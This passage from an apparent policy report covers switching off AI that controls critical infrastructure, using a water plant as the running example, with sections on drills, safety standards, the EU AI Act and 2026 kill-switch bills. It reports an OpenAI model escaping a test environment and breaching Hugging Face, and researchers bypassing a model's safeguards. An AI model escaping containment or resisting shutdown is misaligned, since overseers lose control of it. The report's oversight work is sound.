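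A test with four crews can reveal a confusing warning or an awkward checklist, but it is too small to measure how often pilots would fail. If all 16 runs were perfect, they would show only that the success rate was above 83%, assuming that four runs by the same crew are independent. If each crew counts as one trial, the lower bound falls to 47%.

The testers could accept so few crews partly because the design had changed. The FAA required that, after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system, safe flight should not depend on how quickly pilots carried out a procedure. When a review found an extremely unlikely computer fault that still needed a timely response, Boeing added the monitor that compares the two flight control computers. The FAA concluded that no remaining failure of the speed trim system, which includes MCAS, required immediate action or exceptional skill.

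The testers also measured whether pilots were strong enough to trim by hand, which the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 had been unable to do. Engineers used a simulator to predict the force needed to turn the trim wheel and checked the predictions in flight, then used a mock-up of the wheels to measure how much force pilots could apply. The FAA flew its own tests and found manual trim adequate in all phases of flight, even for the most critical failures in the safety analysis. The water plant could also compare what a task demands with what people can do, by measuring how long a laboratory test takes before it relies on operators to do one every hour.

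FAA pilots also flew the aircraft to confirm that it could continue and land safely after a complete failure of MCAS and Speed Trim. They tested its behaviour near a stall with and without these functions. Some conditions were too dangerous to test in flight. The aircraft reaches the lowest stall speeds only when it is very light and at low altitude, so Boeing used analysis for those conditions.

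One set of tests led the FAA to reject a manual cutout. A faulty angle-of-attack sensor can set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. Some foreign authorities suggested letting pilots silence a false warning by pulling a circuit breaker. In 42 simulator tests, pilots eventually found and pulled the correct breaker, but they neglected the flying while doing so and did not keep their seat belts and harnesses properly fastened. One pilot had to leave the seat. In another case, the crew pulled the wrong breaker, which also silenced the warning but created new hazards that they did not detect. The FAA decided that the risk outweighed the benefit. Tests of a kill switch should also cover what happens when somebody presses the wrong switch.

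The results also went out of date when the software changed. An early evaluation of the revised software found that pilots needed ground training but no flight training. After several more modifications, the FAA and three foreign authorities evaluated it again and also required simulator sessions. The foreign authorities' involvement may have contributed to the stricter result. An AI's supplier may retrain its model every few months, so a plant has to decide which tests to repeat after each new version.

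### Seventy-two hours without AI

A proposal from the AI safety field would require an institution to show that it can run for 72 hours without AI, under stress and with its current staff, while keeping errors within agreed limits. The institution would also measure how long it takes to reach safe manual control. For a chemical plant, the target might be to show that a unit is stable and within its prescribed limits 30 minutes after the AI is switched off.

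Under the proposal, operators at the console could also declare an AI emergency without waiting for a specialist team, and the shift supervisor would decide how long the AI stayed off. Cybersecurity staff would investigate but could not veto an urgent safety decision. The institution would record the time to safe control, its error rate without AI, and the share of staff who had taken part in a drill.

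The proposal comes with a hypothetical example in which an AI has optimised a distillation column and sorted its alarms for three years. When the AI starts to behave erratically, the staff switch it off. They expect to stabilise the column in 15 to 30 minutes but find that it could take much longer, and one junior operator has never run the column without the AI. The example is a useful script for a discussion exercise, but it is not evidence of how long a real plant would take to stabilise.

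The time to safe manual control also needs a careful definition, because an operator can type a new dose within a minute of the trip and still get it wrong. The water plant could measure it from the trip to the first of two consecutive laboratory samples within the permitted range. It should report the slowest result as well as the average, because an average of 20 minutes can include a night shift that took two hours.

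The choice of 72 hours is somewhat arbitrary. At the water plant, it covers nine eight-hour shifts, so each of five operators would work about two of them. That is long enough to include nights and some tired people, but it is only a seventh of a three-week lockout. CI Fortify, US government guidance for a different problem, tells operators of critical infrastructure to plan for isolated operation "for weeks to months" and to practise changing to manual, Cybersecurity Dive reports. According to TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation*, operators should also assume that telecommunications, the internet and their suppliers may be unreliable. A drill in which they can telephone the AI's supplier for advice may therefore be too easy.

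### Drills in 2025 and 2026

Few organisations, if any, appear to have published results from a 2025 or 2026 drill in which they switched off an AI and ran a plant without it. Some may have run such drills privately. The most similar public exercises removed communications rather than an AI.

On 8 July 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) scheduled a national drill for water utilities called "A Day without SCADA". SCADA is the software utilities use to monitor and control distant equipment. In the scenario, utilities lost remote SCADA connections, cloud services, email and internet telephones. WaterISAC's *EPA to Conduct 2026 National Cyber Drill Focused on Operating Without Telecommunications* (2026) explains that utilities would test their manual processes and look for hidden dependencies. The drill was a two-hour webinar, so it was better suited to finding gaps in a plan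 than to showing that a night shift could carry it out. EPA says an earlier information session covered ways to test the change from automated to manual operation.

The Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026) refers to reports of cyberattacks on water systems in at least seven states, which gave water utilities reason to practise manual operation whether or not they used AI. In September, the Department of Energy's *2026 Resilient Communications Drill* asked participants to test their backup communications, which a plant without its AI might also need, but did not test manual operation.

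Drills may also overestimate how willing people are to work by hand. HSToday's *Bridging the Cyber-Physical Divide* recounts that a surprising number of younger staff walked off the job when a large healthcare system returned to paper records after a ransomware attack. It does not name the organisation or give the number who left, so it is weak evidence. Still, people who agree to a three-day exercise may be unwilling to work three weeks of overtime.

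### A test programme for the water plant

The programme below repeats the cheap tests often and uses live drills only for what cannot be tested without people. Its numbers are illustrative and based on keeping chlorine between 1 and 3 milligrams per litre. A real plant would take its limits from its regulator.

| Test | When | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger, with recorded and injected faults | after every change to the AI or the monitor | catches all 299 injected faults; no trips in a year of fault-free recordings |
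| Cut, one method at a time | every three months | the controller accepts no AI target once that method's stated time has passed |
| Latch, on a spare controller | before every software update | the AI stays out after a restart, a power cut, the update and a restored backup |
| Operators, in a simulator | twice a year for each operator | names the cause of the trip and reaches safe manual control within 30 minutes |
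| One live shift by hand | monthly | safe manual control within 30 minutes; chlorine always in range |
| 72 hours by hand | yearly, in a different season each time | as for one shift, with no AI target accepted, no help from the supplier and no shift over 12 hours |

If the cut or the latch fails, the AI should stop controlling the dose until engineers have repaired and retested the switch. If the operators fail, the AI could continue as an adviser while they train, since a plant cannot safely revert to manual control if its staff cannot dose by hand.

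The live drills need a way to stop early. The AI can keep calculating targets that only an engineer sees, and the engineer can end the drill if chlorine goes below 1.3 or above 2.7. Ending it early should count as a failure, because otherwise no drill could fail. This protection also makes the drill unrealistic, because the operators know that a working AI is available and that somebody will step in, and neither would be true after a real permanent trip. The first real trip will therefore test things that no drill has covered, and the plant should record it as carefully as a planned test.

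Twelve eight-hour shifts and one 72-hour drill add up to 168 hours a year, or about 2% of the time. At an expected 0.0001 serious contaminations per hour, the drills would cause 0.017 a year. If the practice halves the expected number in a real three-week reversion, from 0.05 to 0.025, the drills would be worthwhile only if a real reversion happened more often than about once every 18 months, ignoring any hidden faults that the drills reveal. But an hour of drill should be much safer than an hour of real manual operation, because the drills take place in calm weather with an engineer on watch. If it does a tenth of the harm, the drills are worthwhile even with one real reversion in 15 years. A plant that expects fewer than that should move more of its practice to the simulator.

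## Standards, certification and law

After a year of these tests, somebody outside the water plant would have to judge whether the results are good enough. In aviation, rail and nuclear power, owners often organize such results into a safety case, which is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. A safety case for a permanent reversion has to support six claims.

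| Claim | Main evidence | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|
| The switch acts when needed | injected faults, proof tests, maintenance records | faults in the AI that no tester thought of injecting |
| It seldom acts otherwise | replayed recordings, a log of spurious trips | too few years of recordings |
| It removes all AI control | targets recorded at the controller, a list of everything that uses the AI's output | a connection that nobody put on the list |
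| The removal lasts | restarts, power cuts, updates and restored backups on a spare controller | differences between the spare and the installed controller |
| People can run the system for as long as it lasts | simulator sessions, live shifts, 72-hour drills, a staffing plan | the second and third weeks, which no drill covers |
| Return is controlled | a reset procedure, named approvers, results from the AI's trial stages | pressure on the approvers to restart |

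Some of these claims compete, because a lower trip threshold causes more spurious trips and a longer lockout means more weeks of manual dosing. The certifier should assess the claims together and check that the staffing plan covers the whole lockout. A plant that locks its AI out for three weeks but has enough staff for only one week of manual dosing has not made its case for certification, even if the latch and the operators each passed their tests.

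None of the main standards and laws on AI requires an AI to stay out once people have removed it. At most, they require that people can intervene.

### Functional safety standards

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety equipment, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function needed no more than once a year, the level depends on its average probability of failure on demand. IEC 61511 adapts the standard to process plants.

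| Level | Average probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 |

In the earlier proof-test example, a complete yearly test gave the switch a failure probability of 0.0044, in the SIL 2 range. A yearly test that found only 80% of the faults gave 0.012, in the SIL 1 range. Neither figure includes failures of the trigger. The robot-arm monitor that Darwish and colleagues tested missed 12 of 118 failures across the four policies, or 10.2%, which is just too high for SIL 1. A switch with that monitor as its only trigger could not reach any SIL, however reliable its relay was.

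The figures also omit errors by the operators who take over. Process-safety analysts often assume that an operator fails to respond correctly to an alarm one time in ten. If the water plant's operators failed that often after a trip, a reversion using the switch with a 0.0044 probability of failure would fail about 10.4% of the time. A perfect switch would lower this only to 10%, so spending on training would do much more good than spending on better relays.

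Certification requires more than a low failure probability, because that figure leaves out design errors. IEC 61508 deals with these through rules on how engineers specify, write and check software, but the rules are hard to apply to a learned model. The 2010 edition does not recommend using AI for fault correction at SIL 2 or above. A switch built from relays and fixed limits avoids the difficulty of applying these rules to a learned monitor.

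ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report on AI and functional safety, classifies AI by how the system uses it and by how well existing safety standards can deal with the technology. A learned monitor that can trip the switch would be part of the safety function and would need the most evidence. The AI that chooses chlorine doses is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly. If a fault in this AI drives the chlorine too high several times a year, for example, the plant's safety trip has to act more often than the once a year assumed in the table above. Installing an AI can therefore undermine the certification of safety equipment even when the equipment itself is unchanged.

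TR 5469 also discusses conventional software that supervises an AI or takes over from it, which is the basic structure of a reversion. However, it contains guidance rather than requirements, so a plant cannot be certified to it. ISO and IEC have been preparing the TS 22440 series to supply the requirements. IEC 61508 leaves the safe state and the reset to each owner's safety specification, so an owner may choose a three-week lockout or none.

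### Aviation and nuclear power

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first formal proposal for rules on trustworthy AI in November 2025. The proposal covers machine learning that assists people or shares tasks with them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. It builds on a classification scheme that EASA set out in a 2024 concept paper. At the lower levels of the scheme, the user keeps full authority over every decision. At a middle level, the AI can decide and act while a person supervises and can override it. At a higher level, a person steps in only after an alert, and at the top level nobody supervises. The scheme ranks systems by how far people can intervene, and has no separate level for an AI that cannot return after an intervention.

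Two FAA directives on the Boeing 737 MAX made a reversion permanent by law, although they concerned conventional software. The 2018 directive covered the cutout switches, and the 2020 directive required airlines to install redesigned software with latches that hold for the rest of the flight. The FAA issued both in response to a known fault. A regulator could do the same for a particular AI without a general rule on permanence, but probably only after the AI had failed.

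Nuclear regulators have so far published principles rather than rules for AI. In 2024, the regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States issued joint considerations for developers. These start from existing nuclear safety principles and call for more effort when the AI is more autonomous or its failure would have worse consequences. The NRC's strategic plan for AI has a similar scale of autonomy, from systems that offer people insights to systems that act without human intervention. Neither document sets a lockout period. For reactor protection, the binding rules are still those for conventional equipment, including the operator reset in IEEE 603.

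### The stop button in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state". These duties apply as far as they are appropriate and proportionate.

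An AI that sorts job applications can do no further harm once it has stopped, but at the water plant the chlorine dose can stay wrong after the AI has halted safely. Article 14 does not specify who must take over the process, who may restart the AI or how soon. A button would appear to satisfy the article whether the operator could reset it a minute later or it locked the AI out for three weeks.

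Other articles of the EU AI Act fill part of the gap. Article 15 mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But the Act does not clearly require those people to be able to do the system's work by hand for weeks, such as dosing a town's water. Someone can be competent to monitor an AI and stop it without being able to do that.

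It is also uncertain whether the Act would treat the dosing AI as high-risk. The high-risk list includes AI used as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's definition of a safety component includes any whose failure endangers health, which fits an AI that sets chlorine doses. However, the introductory text describes safety components of infrastructure as protective systems that are not necessary for the infrastructure to function, such as water-pressure monitors. An owner could argue that the dosing AI is part of the plant's normal operation, so it is outside the list. For aircraft, trains and cars, Article 14 mostly does not apply directly, because the EU intends to add equivalent requirements to the rules for those sectors.

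The duties do not apply yet because an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). For the listed uses, including critical infrastructure, they start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI built into regulated products, they start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The European Commission had argued that companies could hardly comply while the supporting technical standards were unfinished. That argument is reasonable for paperwork and testing, but plants can fit a stop button before the standards are finished.

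### The December 2025 guidance

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partner agencies fits the water plant better than the AI Act does, because it deals with physical processes. Besides the failsafes and fallback thresholds described earlier, it contains several less prominent recommendations that would help a plant support its safety case.

CISA advises owners to negotiate the conditions for disabling a product's AI features and to keep the operator in control of that decision. This matters because some industrial devices now come with AI built in, and a plant cannot remove it if the vendor has made it an integral part of the controller. Owners should also ask whether the product can run on site without continuous access to the vendor's cloud, so that a supplier's outage need not force a reversion to manual control.

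The guidance recommends logging the AI under its own identity, separate from those of people and other machines. After a trip, the plant could then check whether any target came from the AI, if the AI cannot use another account. CISA also prefers designs that push data out of the plant's network to the AI without giving the AI a standing connection back in. This would suit an AI that only advises people. An AI that sets the dose needs some route back in, and the switch has to close every such route.

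CISA tells owners to compare how many false alarms they expect from a trigger with how often real faults occur, the same comparison that showed some monitors to be unsuitable for a permanent switch. It says large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants. An owner who follows this advice would not let a language model decide when to trip or reset the switch.

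CISA also recommends defining a known good state so that staff can tell when to restore a system from a backup, but the restoration must not reset the latch.

The agencies warn that AI may not meet the strict safety standards that critical infrastructure requires, that its decisions can be hard to audit, and that current AI standards mostly suit office computing. BP and several security companies contributed to the document, so it reflects some industrial experience. But it is voluntary, and because it sets no test for returning control to the AI, a plant could follow all of it and still have a switch to manual control that any operator can reverse.

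### How Montana dropped its requirement

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (Senate Bill 212, 2025) was mainly meant to protect the private use of computers from government restriction. An earlier version of its section on critical infrastructure under AI control would have required something close to a reversion, but lawmakers rewrote that section before they passed the bill.

| | As introduced | As enacted |
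|---|---|---|
| AI covered | any machine-learning system that controls all or part of a critical facility | only a system that makes, or is a substantial factor in, a "consequential decision" |
| Removing the AI | the user must be able to disable its control and revert to human control "within a reasonable amount of time" | no requirement |
| Running without it | a fallback mechanism and a plan to continue operating | no requirement |
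| Review | annual review and testing | no requirement |
| Policy | a risk management policy covering the fallback | a reasonable risk management policy |

Even the original text covered only two of the six claims. The owner would have had to show that people could remove the AI's control and then keep the facility running. The text did not require the removal to be permanent, so an operator could have restored the AI at once. It also did not define a reasonable time.

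The text enacted by the Montana Legislature has owners write the policy after deploying the AI, sets no deadline, and accepts a plan prepared under federal requirements. The version now in force, Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), directs owners to consider a recognised framework, such as the AI framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). That framework recommends having a way to disengage or deactivate an AI that behaves unexpectedly. A conscientious owner might therefore install a switch, but one who considered the recommendation and rejected it could still argue that the policy was reasonable.

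Lawmakers also changed the part of the Act that limits future regulation. Restrictions on computing must serve a compelling government interest, and the first version listed returning a facility to human control as an example of such an interest. The enacted version replaces that example with having a risk management policy. The list of examples is open-ended, so a later rule on reversion could still pass the test, but its defenders could no longer cite the statute as direct support.

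There is little public explanation for the change. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) reports that an amendment removed the shutdown requirement but gives no reason. The sponsor, Senator Daniel Zolnikov, said more generally that most states were regulating AI because of "fear-mongering" and that this was unfair to business. MultiState also describes a national retreat from AI regulation that spring, driven by fear of Chinese competition and the change of policy under President Trump. These views probably made lawmakers more willing to soften the bill, but they do not explain the removal of this particular requirement. Cost may have been one concern, since a small utility might find it expensive to maintain and test a fallback every year.

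### The kill-switch bills of 2026

The 2026 proposals would instead require the developer of an AI model to be able to shut it down, and some versions would also let the government order a shutdown. For a plant that depended on the model, a shutdown would be another withdrawal like the one in June, and the operators would have to take over.

The most detailed proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the U.S. Congress on 23 July. It covers models that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, if the company that offers them earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. Developers would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts, and shut it down entirely. They would also have to report serious incidents within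 15 days.

The Department of Homeland Security could order any of these measures after an incident. The bill's definition of an incident includes unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage, interference with a shutdown, and loss of control. Loss of control can include an AI that pursues an unintended goal and disobeys its operator in critical infrastructure, so a fault at one water plant might count. An order based on that fault could affect every other user of the same model, although the bill requires a proportionate response.

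For those other users, the details matter a good deal:

- **Backup.** When it writes the rules, the department must consider moving dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. An earlier version would keep the water plant's AI running, but on a model that the plant may never have tested.
- **Disruption.** The department must also consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules. The clause on emergency orders does not repeat this duty.
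- **Notice.** The developer must notify users as soon as practicable after an order, so the AI may disappear first.
- **Appeal.** The developer has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the department has five days to answer. The order stays in force meanwhile. The bill gives the plant no such right.
- **Duration.** The bill sets no time limit for an order and no test for lifting it.

A plant would therefore have to plan for at least a week (168 hourly doses) without the AI while the developer appealed, and possibly for much longer. In the terms of the safety case, the order would make the removal last, but nobody could tell the operators how long they would have to cope without the AI.

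### Arguments for and against

Supporters of the bill point out that no law currently guarantees that developers can stop their most powerful systems. In *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI argues that Congress should settle this before a crisis occurs. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares the switch to the brakes that let people drive fast, and expects developers who can stop their systems to win more customers. The comparison works less well for a water plant, which cannot simply stop. The announcement also cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. That is strong support for the principle, but the poll did not measure how many would accept losing a service that depended on the model.

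The sponsors cite two incidents from 2026. In one, an OpenAI model escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*, lawmakers see this as evidence that voluntary commitments are not enough. The other was the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu says the government "had to awkwardly use an export law" for it.

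The bill probably would not have covered either case. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers only incidents that occur outside structured testing and involve models offered to others, whereas the Hugging Face breach began in a test of an unreleased model. The June order followed a report that researchers had bypassed a model's safeguards, and the bill's list of incidents does not clearly include such a bypass. A dedicated law could still give users more protection than they had in June, when no procedure existed to protect the services that relied on the models.

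Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates objects that AI systems cannot yet seize computers and resist being shut down, and he would prefer mandatory monitoring, according to Giella (2026) in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*. The June withdrawal supports part of this objection, since Anthropic cut off access without any such law. It does not show that every developer could do so, or that the ability will last as models improve.

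Other critics focus on how officials would use the power. Klaassen and Frazier argue that the proposals leave it dangerously unclear when a shutdown would be justified. *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, accuses the sponsors of making policy from science fiction. Feldgoise and colleagues are less hostile, but warn that a broader intervention may cause more collateral disruption. They suggest that officials first identify the least disruptive measure that would stop the incident. For a fault in one plant's AI, that would normally be the plant's own switch. Shutting down the whole model makes more sense if the same fault could appear everywhere, or if someone is misusing the model in many places at once.

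### Where the proposals stand

Congress had not passed any of the bills by the end of November 2026. Giella describes two other American bills, and Feldgoise and colleagues cite an order by the governor of California. Hale (2026), *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, is the source for the British government's position.

| Proposal | What it would do | Latest status |
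|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | require developers to be able to shut models down, and let the government order it | in the House Homeland Security Committee on 30 November |
| AI Emergency Button Act, from Senator John Kennedy | require developers to give people a way to shut the system down | blocked in the Senate in September |
| Stop Rogue AI Act, from Representatives Mike Lawler and Josh Gottheimer | have NIST write standards for identifying AI agents, monitoring them and revoking their access | introduced in the House |
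| California executive order | speed up independent oversight and advance the creation of a kill switch | issued by Governor Gavin Newsom on 18 September |
| Calls for a British kill switch | give the United Kingdom a way to shut down AI | rejected by the government, as reported on 14 September |

Lieu wants Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before the session ends. Otherwise, the bill will lapse in January 2027 and its sponsors will have to start again. They may then be in a stronger position, because Democrats will control both chambers and Lieu will be the fourth-ranking Democrat in the House. But Giella recalls that President Trump promised before the elections to veto Democratic legislation, though AI is one of the few subjects on which the parties often agree.

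The British refusal would not protect a British water plant from a shutdown if the plant used an American model. An order from Washington could still remove the model, as the June order did for users everywhere. A British switch might also have little effect on a model that runs in the United States.

Plants can reduce this risk without new legislation. Some companies already include terms similar to a kill switch in their contracts with AI vendors, according to TechTarget. The water plant could ask its supplier for the right to disconnect the AI at any time, advance notice of a withdrawal where the law allows it, and a promise not to substitute another model without the plant's consent. A contract cannot override a government order, so the plant would still need operators who can choose the dose themselves.
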